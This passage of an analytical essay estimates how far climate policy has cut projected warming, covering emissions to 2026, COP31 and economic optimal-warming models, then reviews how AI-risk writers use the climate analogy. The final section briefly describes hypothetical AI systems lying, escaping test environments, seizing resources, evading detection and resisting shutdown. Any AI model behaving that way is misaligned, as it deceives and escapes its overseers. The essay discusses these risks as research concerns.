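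It could also be an underestimate. Hausfather and colleagues note that modellers built many of these baselines after clean energy had already become somewhat cheaper, so they already include some of the progress. Earlier baselines were higher, at 3.7°C to 4.8°C in the IPCC's 2014 report. Climate Action Tracker's 3.6°C included the policies governments already had in 2015, and its analysts would presumably have projected more warming without them.

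The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the high baselines were never plausible. *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) builds on a 1995 argument by Jesse Ausubel, a researcher at Rockefeller University. Ausubel observed that the carbon intensity of the world's energy, meaning the carbon released per unit of energy used, had been falling since at least 1900 as people moved from coal to oil and gas and then to nuclear power. This had happened "without gloomy climate forecasts or dirty taxes". Yet in the IPCC's 1990 "business as usual" scenario the decline reversed, which Ausubel called technical regression. He thought a baseline should include the improvement that happens without climate policy.

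Pielke extended the series to 2024:

| | 1900 | 1990 | 2024 | 2100 if the trend continues | 2100 in High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.471 |

Pielke estimates that carbon intensity has fallen by 0.40% a year since 1900. In the High scenario, it falls at about that rate until 2050, then rises slightly. He compares this to the 1990 scenario and sees no good reason for it. He does approve of High's treatment of coal. Coal use reaches 1.5 times today's level by 2100, which he considers extreme but plausible.

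Ausubel's argument is a serious objection to crediting the climate response with the whole improvement since 2011. If energy was becoming cleaner before governments had climate policies, some of the later improvement would have happened without them.

However, Pielke's own figures show that the trend was not very reliable. The carbon intensity of the world's energy fell by 0.40% a year from 1900 to 1990, but by only about 0.2% a year from 1990 to 2024, largely because China and India burned so much more coal. A modeller in 2011 therefore had some reason to doubt that the old trend would continue. The slowdown is also a problem for people who credit policy, because it came after 1990, when governments had promised to act.

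Emissions also depend on how much energy people use, and the trend covers only carbon intensity. If carbon intensity in High kept falling at the long-run rate after 2050, fossil emissions in 2100 would be about 42 billion tonnes instead of 53. Over the half-century, the difference adds up to roughly 280 billion tonnes, or 0.13°C, so the world would warm by about 3.2°C instead of 3.3°C. This is a rough calculation that Pielke does not make himself, but it suggests that someone can accept Ausubel's trend and still expect more than 3°C without climate policy. Energy use in High grows by only about half by 2100, and faster growth would raise the baseline further.

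Pielke has a second method that doesn't require imagining a world without policy. Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, updates a paper he wrote with Matthew Burgess and Justin Ritchie in 2022. He takes 1,318 scenarios from the IPCC database and calculates how fast fossil emissions grow in each one between 2005 and 2050. He keeps those whose growth rates are within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points a year of the growth in actual emissions so far and in the IEA's projections to 2050. The median warming by 2100 in these scenarios is 2.1°C, compared with 2.2°C in the original paper.

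Pielke's 2.1°C is much lower than Medium's 2.9°C partly because he tests the scenarios only up to 2050, and in many of those that pass, governments cut emissions steeply afterwards. Of the seven new scenarios, only Medium-low, in which policy becomes much stricter after 2040, falls within his plausible range. His 2.1°C also relies on the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, in which emissions fall by about 1% a year. When he uses the IEA's Current Policies Scenario instead, in which emissions stay near today's level, he gets 2.7°C.

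So Pielke, UNEP, Climate Action Tracker and Hausfather largely agree about warming under current policies, with median estimates between 2.6°C and 2.9°C. They disagree about the past, and Pielke's filter cannot settle that because it tests scenarios against emissions from a world that had already subsidised solar power and passed hundreds of climate laws. A scenario of a world that had done neither might fail his test for that reason.

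The best available estimate of the improvement seems to be 0.6°C or 0.7°C, but estimates from about 0.3°C to about 1.1°C are defensible. The low end uses a baseline of 3.2°C, based on Ausubel's trend, and the high end uses UNEP's "just below 4°C" for 2015. All of these figures include the effects of both policy and technology. Hausfather and colleagues say it is hard to isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement, since clean energy would probably have kept getting cheaper without it. But they also reject the idea that technology improves by itself, and the history of solar power supports them.

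### Working out a score

The share of the needed improvement that the world has made is:

score = (baseline − current projection) ÷ (baseline − target)

A score of 0% means the response has achieved nothing, and 100% means current policies are enough to meet the target. The table applies the formula to four starting points, each paired with a current projection that could reasonably be compared with it.

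| Baseline | Current projection | Share of the way to 2°C | Share of the way to 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2°C (High, with Ausubel's trend) | 2.9°C | 25% | 18% |
| 3.5°C (average of the IPCC baselines) | 2.8°C | 47% | 35% |
| 3.6°C (Climate Action Tracker, 2015) | 2.7°C | 56% | 43% |
| 4.7°C (SSP5-8.5) | 2.9°C | 67% | 56% |

The current projections differ by only 0.2°C, while the baselines (the warming expected without the response) differ by 1.5°C, so estimates of progress depend mostly on the baseline. If the current projection is 2.8°C, projected warming has fallen more than halfway to 2°C only if the baseline was above 3.6°C, and more than halfway to 1.5°C only if it was above 4.1°C. Reasonable people disagree about whether the baseline was above 3.6°C, so they can also disagree about whether the response has gone more than halfway to 2°C.

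The response looks more successful if the world was originally heading for more warming. Campaigners who say it was heading for RCP8.5 therefore have to credit governments and engineers with covering about two-thirds of the distance to 2°C, while Pielke, who thinks RCP8.5 was always absurd, has to give them less credit.

The current projection affects the score less, but replacing 2.8°C with 2.9°C in the second row still lowers the score for 2°C from 47% to 40%. A revision of that size could come entirely from better data, so small differences between scores mean little.

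The score also depends on how sensitive the climate turns out to be, which people cannot control. If the average baseline and Medium both warmed the planet by a quarter less than expected, Medium would end at the bottom of its range, 2.2°C, and the baseline at about 2.7°C. The same policies would then have covered about 70% of the distance to 2°C. If Medium ended at the top of its range, 3.9°C, the baseline would be about 4.7°C and the score about 30%.

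Ending the projections in 2100 makes the response look somewhat better than it is. In the Medium scenario, people are still emitting 34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, so the planet keeps warming. Hausfather estimates that if emissions continue, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150, compared with about 3% by 2100. Pielke (2026) objects to such figures in *Fool Us Once*, noting that the scenario team did not base emissions after 2100 on any model of policy or technology. He thinks Hausfather is using those emissions to bring back the temperatures of RCP8.5 under another name. In the High scenario, total emissions by 2150 are about the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100. Pielke is right that nobody can forecast the policies of the twenty-second century, but Hausfather doesn't need such a forecast to show that the planet will still be warming in 2100 if emissions have only slowed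 by then.

The improvement could also be reversed, because a current-policy projection includes the future effects of laws that later governments could repeal. If they did, and the world followed the High scenario to 3.3°C, the improvement from a 3.5°C baseline would shrink from 47% to 13% of the distance to 2°C.

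## 2021 to 2026: stalled policy and the loss of the 1.5°C limit

Most of the improvement in projected warming came before 2022. Since then, several governments have repealed climate policies, annual fossil fuel emissions have reached new highs, and the UN Environment Programme has concluded that the world can no longer avoid going well past 1.5°C. Over the same years, clean energy spread faster than forecasters expected.

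### Where emissions stand

Fossil CO2 emissions rose from 31.3 billion tonnes in 2009 to about 38.4 billion in 2025. They grew by an average of about 1.3% a year, down from more than 2% a year in the 2000s. Growth has been slower still since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. *New figures confirm* (2025), from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, puts 2025 emissions 10% above their 2015 level, which is growth of about 1% a year. Emissions are expected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, mostly because of the Iran conflict's effect on oil.

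The Global Carbon Project projects that total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use changes, will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. According to Carbon Brief, the whole increase comes from land use, mainly because a strong El Niño has dried out South-East Asia and worsened peat fires there. The total would have fallen slightly if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level.

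The longer-term trend is more encouraging, with total CO2 emissions growing by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7% a year in the previous decade. But this overstates progress on fossil fuels, because land-use emissions averaged 21% less than in the previous decade, and their decline offset more than half of the continuing growth in fossil emissions. Land-use emissions are also much harder to estimate.

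### China and India

China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, so it heavily influences the global trend. The Global Carbon Project calculated in 2025 that growth in Chinese emissions had slowed from 6.7% a year between 2005 and 2014 to nearly 2.5% a year in the following decade. More recently they seem to have stopped growing. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*, estimated that they fell by 0.3% in 2025, while the Global Carbon Project had projected a similarly small rise of 0.4%.

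In a later analysis, Myllyvirta dates the peak to March 2024 and describes the period since then as a plateau. Emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1% in the second, when oil became scarce. The Global Carbon Project expects a 0.9% fall for the whole year.

China's power stations are burning more coal even though the country is building enormous amounts of wind and solar. The grid is wasting a growing share of the electricity from wind and solar. Officials set coal plants' prices and the amount of power sent over long-distance lines months in advance, so coal plants gain nothing by producing less when it is sunny or windy. Myllyvirta calculates that power-sector emissions would have fallen in the first half of 2026 without this waste and unusually weak wind. China also opened 30 gigawatts of new coal plants in those six months, the most since 2016, and has another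 204 gigawatts under construction. In 2021 President Xi Jinping promised to reduce coal use gradually between 2026 and 2030, but the government now plans only for it to "enter a plateau".

India produces 8% of fossil emissions, and its emissions are growing faster than those of any other large emitter. According to India Energy and Climate Pulse's *India's Emissions Rebound in 2026 Following the 2025 Slowdown* (2026), they rose by only 1.1% in 2025 and will rise by 4.4% in 2026. Weather explains much of the swing. In 2025 early rain reduced the need for air conditioning and filled hydroelectric reservoirs, and in 2026 El Niño did the opposite. Growth averages about 2.7% over the two years, somewhat below the earlier trend of 3.5%.

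Clean energy may be slowing the growth of India's emissions as well. Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) finds no growth in emissions from electricity between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Solar generation in 2026 is up by 36%. But total electricity generation grew by 8.9% in the first ten months of the year, and coal plants supplied most of the increase. India's emissions are expected to rise by about 0.13 billion tonnes, slightly more than China's are expected to fall.

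### Are global emissions near a peak?

Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) raises the possibility that emissions are about to peak and then fall much faster than the group had thought. The plateau in China's emissions supports this. So does Deng and colleagues' finding that global emissions from electricity generation fell by 0.9% in 2025, even as overall fossil emissions rose by 0.7%.

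According to UNEP's 2026 report, it is too soon to say whether global greenhouse gas emissions have begun to fall. Emissions in 2025 were about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but the estimate is uncertain by more than 5 billion tonnes either way. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Emissions can also rise again in rich countries. The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026) reports that, according to UNEP, the United States had the largest increase of any country in 2025, mostly because it burned more coal.

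Earlier dips are another reason for caution. According to CSIRO, fossil emissions fell during both oil crises of the 1970s and early 1980s, by 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, by 1.5% in the financial crisis and by 5.7% in the pandemic. Each time they later rose to new highs. The fall in 2026 is smaller than any of the last three, and its cause could soon disappear.

Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, points out that emissions are currently above all of the main new emissions scenarios, including the highest, called High. He also warns against reading much into this, because the scenarios have barely begun to diverge, and emissions are about as close to a path with very rapid cuts as they are to High. Part of the gap may come from revised accounting, since the 2026 carbon budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3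 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think cement reabsorbs less CO2 than they had assumed. El Niño also pushed up the 2026 total. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the world is heading for 3.3°C, but it does show that emissions have not yet started to follow any of the lower paths.

A long plateau now looks more likely than a return to the growth of the 2000s, but the planet would keep warming.

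### The loss of the 1.5°C limit

In its annual reports, UNEP used to measure the gap between governments' plans and a path that kept warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning that warming would exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C, if at all. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that no such path remains. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass 1.5°C around 2030.

UNEP now uses a "lowest possible" overshoot path instead. On this path, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7°C to 1.8°C, and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that this path requires with those that governments have pledged, all measured from 2025 levels.

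| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Current pledges, if governments keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | |

Emissions would have to fall by an average of 5.7% a year for a decade to follow the first path. A country group starting in 2019, before the delay, could have met the stricter goal by cutting 5.0% a year. Le Quéré and her colleagues found a median fall of 2.4% a year even among the countries that were making progress.

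Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, more than seven years of current emissions, and storing it permanently. Planting trees already removes a good deal, though deforestation releases more. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour, according to the Global Carbon Project.

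Some officials still describe 1.5°C as the goal. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, saying that the world now needs to approach it "from above". This is reasonable advice, since a short, small overshoot would do less harm than a long, large one, but judging past policy this way risks making the target impossible to miss. A change in the emissions path used to measure progress has already made the response look 9 billion tonnes better on paper, without any action by governments. Pledges for 2035 would fall 25 billion tonnes short of the old path, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, but 16 billion tonnes short of the new one.

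The 2°C limit is still achievable. CSIRO reports that people can emit about 1,035 billion more tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of staying below it. That is 24 years of emissions at the current rate, compared with less than four years for 1.5°C. Pledges for 2035 cover about half of the cut that UNEP's 2°C path requires, and current policies would deliver less than the pledges.

### Repeals, withdrawals and a failed summit

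Climate Action Tracker finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with new policies and repeals cancelling each other out. It singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for reversing policies.

The United States retreated furthest. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars that it had expanded in 2022. The country formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for most federal limits on them. The repeal makes it harder for a later president to restore the limits quickly.

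Canada ended its carbon tax on consumers in April 2025 and later agreed to drop a planned cap on emissions from oil and gas production, though large industrial plants still pay a carbon price. New Zealand reopened its waters to oil and gas exploration and lowered its 2050 target for cuts in farming and waste methane from 24–47% to 14–24%.

These reversals have had a small effect on projected warming. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to its projection for pledges. UNEP's 2025 report put the combined effect of the US withdrawal and policy changes at about 0.1°C, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Tandon and Keating write that UNEP expected lower emissions in other countries would probably outweigh the American reversals in the next few years. UNEP made that judgement before the Environmental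 Protection Agency revoked its finding.

Diplomacy also went badly. At the COP28 summit in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. At COP31, which Turkey hosted in Antalya in November 2026 with Australia leading the negotiations, they could not agree on a main political statement. The draft "Antalya pact" contained no clear commitment to reduce fossil fuel use or increase climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft in the final hours.

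Accounts differ over who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group of countries blocking any language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refusing to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, which often sides with developing countries, and report that many of those countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Both accounts are consistent with the problem that UN climate decisions need consensus, which lets a few oil exporters keep a commitment out and a few European governments then reject the remaining text.

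Negotiators at the summit failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions, though they made some other decisions, including limited ones on support for workers and for countries struck by climate disasters. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035, up from roughly a fifth today. China already gets 30% this way and plans to reach 35% by 2030, for reasons that have little to do with the summit.

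### What would survive without policy?

If policy has stalled for five years and projected warming has hardly risen, the most likely explanation is that clean technology has become cheap enough to spread without much policy support, which is offsetting the repeals.

Chinese drivers, for example, are unlikely to go back to petrol because an American president repeals a tax credit. When oil prices rose in 2026, they charged their electric vehicles much more, and electric trucks passed 45% of new truck sales in China in June. But electric vehicles explain only about a third of the fall in Chinese oil use in the first half of the year, so some of that fall may not last.

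Solar power's low cost does less to replace existing coal plants than to prevent new ones. A new solar farm can be cheaper than a new coal plant but not cheaper than running an old one, since the owner has already paid for the old plant and only has to buy coal. Electricity markets can also prevent cheap power from reaching customers, as they do in China. In India, most coal plants cannot regularly run below 55% of their capacity, so operators sometimes have to turn off solar farms at midday. Governments can fix such problems by changing market rules or paying for transmission lines and storage. Otherwise, building more solar panels will achieve less and less.

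Other cuts depend almost entirely on policy. Brazil reduced Amazon deforestation by 31% in 2024, but a government that stopped enforcing the law could quickly reverse that gain. Steelmakers have little reason to pay more to produce clean steel unless a law or a carbon price makes them. Removing CO2 from the air earns little unless a government or a company volunteers to pay for it.

Even a worldwide rollback of climate policy, as in the High scenario, would preserve perhaps a third of the improvement in projected warming. A reversal in one large country would undo much less. But the further cuts needed to stay below 2°C still depend mostly on government action.

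### How much warming counts as success?

The Paris targets are political choices. Governments took scientific advice on the risks, and small island states pushed hard for 1.5°C because more warming threatened their survival. Economists have instead tried to calculate an optimal level of warming.

The best-known estimates of the economically optimal level of warming use DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, which helped earn him a Nobel prize in 2018. In the 2016 version, the optimum was about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus's update, DICE-2023, lowered it to about 2.7°C, which is close to the warming expected under current policies. Martin Hänsel and colleagues had reached a much lower figure in 2020 by changing the inputs to the 2016 version. They ran the model separately with the ethical views of each of more than 170 surveyed experts. About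 three-quarters of the resulting optima were consistent with the 2°C target, and about a third with 1.5°C.

| | DICE-2016 | Hänsel and colleagues | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at 3°C, as a share of world output | 2.1% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Typical yearly discount rate | over 4% | about 2.5% (median expert) | about 4% |
| Optimal warming in 2100 | 3.5°C | below 2°C for most experts | 2.7°C |

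Two of these inputs explain most of the disagreement. One is the discount rate, the percentage by which the value of a future benefit shrinks for each year people have to wait. Economists usually build it up like this:

discount rate = impatience + (weight on inequality × growth in income)

Impatience is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because they live later. The second term reflects that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. The median expert in the survey chose 0.5% for impatience and a weight of 1 on income growth. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2.5%, and it is worth spending up to about $8.50 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now. At a discount rate of 4%, it is worth spending only about $2.

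Nordhaus has long argued that the discount rate should reflect what people earn on their investments, since money spent on the climate could go into other investments that also benefit future generations. His critics reply that market rates reflect how people trade off their own income over time, and are little guide to how much harm they may fairly impose on others. More evidence would not settle this dispute. In DICE-2023, the estimated harm from a tonne of CO2 rises from about $50 to about $175 if the discount rate falls from 4% to 2%.

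The other input is the damage itself. All three versions assume that it grows with the square of warming:

damage as a share of output = a × (warming)²

The damage coefficient a is about 0.35% in DICE-2023 and 0.74% in the version by Hänsel and colleagues, who took it from a statistical review of earlier estimates. Their damage is therefore about twice as large at every temperature. Combined with their lower discount rate, this makes harm a century away count for about nine times as much. They also updated the model's carbon cycle and assumed that people could remove large amounts of CO2 much sooner. Barrage and Nordhaus have since updated the carbon cycle and raised the damage too, which has closed part of the original gap.

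The 3.1% in DICE-2023 also includes much judgement. About half of it came from published studies of specific harms, such as those to farming and health. Barrage and Nordhaus added one percentage point for tipping points, such as melting permafrost, and half a point for harms the studies left out.

Several recent studies point to much larger damage. Earlier researchers mostly compared each country's economy in its own hot and cool years. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) looked instead at years when the whole planet was unusually warm, and estimated that 1°C of warming eventually lowers world output by 12%. Timothy Neal and colleagues (2025) added worldwide weather to existing models, reasoning that a drought abroad can hurt a country through trade. This lowered the optimal amount of warming from 2.7°C to 1.7°C. But there is only one global temperature record, and only a few decades of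 it overlap with good economic data, so it is hard to separate the effect of a hot year from that of an oil shock or recession around the same time.

Another high estimate was retracted in December 2025. Maximilian Kotz and colleagues had reported in *Nature* in 2024 that warming would reduce world income by 19% by mid-century, and central banks had begun using the result. Other economists then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly inflated the losses projected for later in the century. The retraction shows how fragile these calculations can be, though not that damage is small. An optimum somewhat below 2.7°C still seems more likely than one above it, because the newer estimates mostly support a lower optimum and DICE's discount rate is higher than most surveyed experts would choose.

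Even someone who accepts DICE-2023 should not conclude that the world has done about the right amount, because emissions fall far below today's level by 2100 in the model's optimal path but not in the Medium scenario. The central projection also leaves out some of the risk. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, warns that warming projected at just under 3°C could reach 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. By the DICE-2023 formula, damage would then rise from 2.9% to 5.5% of output.

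The formula also allows a different way of scoring progress, by harm avoided instead of degrees. Suppose the response has lowered warming in 2100 from 3.5°C to 2.9°C. Measured in degrees, that is 40% of the way to 2°C. Measured in harm, it is:

(3.5² − 2.9²) ÷ (3.5² − 2²) = 47%

The share is higher because the highest tenths of a degree do the most damage, and they are the first to be avoided. The value of a cancels out, so economists who disagree about the size of the damage can still agree on this figure, provided they accept that damage grows with the square of warming. They would disagree about the value of the improvement, which is 1.3% of world output in 2100 using the damage in DICE-2023 and 2.9% using Hänsel and colleagues' figure.

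## 2018 to 2026: how writers on AI have used the climate record

Most writers on AI risk give the climate record only a sentence or a paragraph. Some cite it to show that people with money at stake can delay action, and others to show that governments are slow or that warnings do not guarantee a solution. A smaller group thinks the response to climate change has gone fairly well and wants people working on AI safety to learn from it.

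### Denial and delay

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes that climate denial caused "dangerous delays" in government action, and he fears that denial of AI risk could do the same. He points out that oil companies rejected the link between fossil fuels and warming despite knowing better. He thinks AI researchers and companies have a similar conflict of interest, because their income depends on being free to develop AI.

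Yampolskiy also compares climate change to a soft takeoff, another name for a slow one, because temperatures rise by a few degrees over a century. The equivalent of a fast takeoff would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week. His point is that AI may be less forgiving than climate change. He does not mention climate when he answers people who expect a slow takeoff and therefore time to prepare. He says only that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case.

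People who think the climate response partly succeeded can agree that there were dangerous delays, but it is less clear that denial caused most of them. Many people who blocked climate policy had other reasons. The US Senate's 1997 vote, for example, was about costs and the exemption for developing countries, and China's emissions grew because the country was industrialising, not because its leaders doubted the physics. Ending denial might have shortened the delay by less than Yampolskiy's comparison suggests.

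By 1990, people who denied climate change were disputing physics that governments had jointly reviewed, whereas people who doubt that AI will be catastrophic are disputing forecasts about systems more capable than any that exist. Yampolskiy partly concedes this difference. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing AI, and calls doubts about superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence there is weaker.

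*Why They Disagree* sets Yampolskiy's reasoning beside a more direct reply from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures along the way, as people have with earlier technologies. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure would leave no second chance. The two men agree about what AI can do now and consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Climate policy offers little evidence on either question.

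*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) repeats the parallel with climate scepticism in one sentence and adds that undue alarm could also do harm. Its survey of 111 AI experts suggests that "denial" is a poor description of most doubters. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find the same subgoals useful, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew more, but people who find the arguments unconvincing also have less reason to study them. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the sample may not be representative.

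Philosophers have relied on the comparison even less. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask in *Artificial Intelligence* why anyone would deploy a dangerous AI system, and remark that some people might ignore the evidence "just as some are unconcerned by climate change". The remark is true whether the climate response failed or partly succeeded. Their answer depends more on competition, and on the possibility that an AI system would appear safe until people deployed it.

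### Risks that arrive in small steps

People tend to examine one dramatic step more closely than many small ones. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had physicists review whether collisions in its largest collider could be dangerous before switching it on in 2008. Nobody held a comparable review before opening another coal-fired power station, because no single station would noticeably change the climate. In a slow takeoff, each new AI system might be only slightly more capable than the last. Developers could then approve every step without anyone deciding whether the whole sequence was safe, and each uneventful release would make people who had worried look alarmist.

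The best reply is that small steps also make mistakes easier to find, because an engineer who changes less at a time is more likely to notice what went wrong. This advantage was mostly missing with climate change, because the ocean delays warming by decades and nobody could feel the effect of last year's emissions. Developers can test a new AI model within days. The tests may mislead them, but they do provide some feedback, so climate change probably makes this danger look worse than it is for AI.

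In 2020 some people working on AI safety drew a similar lesson from COVID-19. Governments had experience of SARS and weeks of warning, yet many did little until March. Others objected that a two-month delay, though slow for a virus, is quick compared with a takeoff lasting years, and that the measures governments took, though late, prevented many deaths. The second objection resembles the argument that the response to climate warnings was a partial success.

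### Warnings that were not enough

Carlsmith comes closest to using climate change as the slow-takeoff argument does. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses "warning shots", incidents in which people catch a fairly weak AI system lying, breaking out of a test environment or taking resources without permission. Optimists expect a gradual takeoff to produce enough of these for society to respond. Carlsmith quotes one of them, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing.

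Carlsmith gives three reasons for doubt. First, developers may notice a problem without solving it, and a quick fix may only hide it. Penalising an AI system for lying, for instance, may only teach it to avoid the lies developers can detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warning shots could become rarer while the danger grows. Third, even when everyone knows that the systems are unsafe, some developers may carry on because they think the risk is small or want the profit.

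Climate change illustrates only the third reason. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and that a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, he writes, the problem is "unsolved, and continuing to escalate". He attributes this to the number of people involved, some of whom deny the problem, and to incentives that reward emitters for doing harm. He infers that, at least in some cases, warnings are not enough.

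Carlsmith's first date, 1896, is a poor starting point. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who made that year's calculation, expected warming to be slow and mostly welcome, so his work was hardly a warning. The other two dates are reasonable. "Unsolved" was accurate in 2022 and still is, but it covers a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith does not mention that projected warming under current policies fell by nearly a degree between 2015 and 2021, although revised models may explain some of that drop.

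However, his conclusion doesn't require the response to have failed. He claims only that warnings are sometimes insufficient, and a late, incomplete response supports that claim too. But the omission makes the example sound more alarming. A reader who thinks nobody acted for three decades will expect less of governments facing AI than a reader who knows what happened in those decades.

Carlsmith himself gives the strongest reply. He expects AI accidents to set off "corrective feedback loops", in which companies recall products and governments pass laws or even ban some systems. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps too little. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans. He grants that AI could do harm more immediately than emissions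 do, and that the harm could be easier to trace. This suggests that governments might respond to AI faster than they did to climate change.

He replies that people can correct only the failures they see, and that cautious developers may lose ground to reckless ones if safety is expensive. Climate change was the easier problem in the first respect, because carbon dioxide does not become harder to detect as it accumulates, whereas AI failures may as systems grow more capable.

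### The decades it took

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, make what is probably the most defensible comparison. They write that climate change took decades to be acknowledged and confronted, and that "for AI, decades could be too long".

This argument implies that people did eventually confront climate change, so it is compatible with partial success. It depends only on the delay before they responded, which was long whether the response counts as a failure or a partial success. If AI allows ten years for a response, governments that start serious work in the thirtieth year would be too late.

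The 25 researchers conclude that governments need rules in place before the danger is obvious. They recommend policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such rules exist, companies would make "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if tests reveal particular dangerous capabilities. The researchers also want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

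Climate policy gives some reason for caution about automatic rules, because governments can repeal them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases worked somewhat like a trigger, because it obliged the agency to limit emissions from new cars. The agency revoked the finding in 2026, but it had lasted 16 years, which would cover much of a slow takeoff.

AI milestones would also be harder to define than a limit on emissions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they recommend large safety margins.

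Someone might also object that governments do not always need decades to act. The same researchers cite medicines, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight already reduces risk. Climate policy may have been unusually slow because it required replacing most of the world's energy supply, whereas rules for the most advanced AI would initially affect only a few companies.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio cites fossil fuel companies as evidence that a firm can profit from actions that harm the public. His other example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. That example is more encouraging than he suggests. An American regulator refused to approve the drug, which spared the United States most of the harm, and Congress strengthened the drug laws in 1962. Drug and oil companies both had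 a financial motive to play down danger, but thalidomide did visible harm within months, and a regulator already had the power to keep it off the market.

Bengio also argues that laws and treaties can take years or decades, so governments should begin before they know when human-level AI will arrive. He adds that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win". By that standard, a partly successful response to AI would be well worth having, even though nobody could tell afterwards how much difference it had made.

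### Climate policy as a model to copy

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman finds the same history encouraging. In his 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, he recalls how hopeless the problem once looked. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, oil and car companies opposed serious action, and nobody had a convincing plan for cutting emissions without giving up prosperity. He thinks that after decades of patient work, climate change is "coming under control".

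He advises people worried about AI to build lasting organisations, form relationships with officials, and work with people who worry about other AI risks. They should offer hope and welcome small early victories, such as a requirement to watermark AI-generated content. They should also expect a messy collection of policies, because subsidies and efficiency standards have achieved more for the climate than elegant ideas such as carbon pricing. Better technology would also help, since governments could not require clean energy until it was affordable.

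Some of this optimism now looks misplaced. Newman cited an estimate of 2.1°C to 2.4°C of warming under existing policies; today's estimate is 2.6°C to 2.9°C. His main example of what patient organising can achieve was the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but Congress cut back its tax credits less than three years after passing it. He was right that clean technology would keep spreading.

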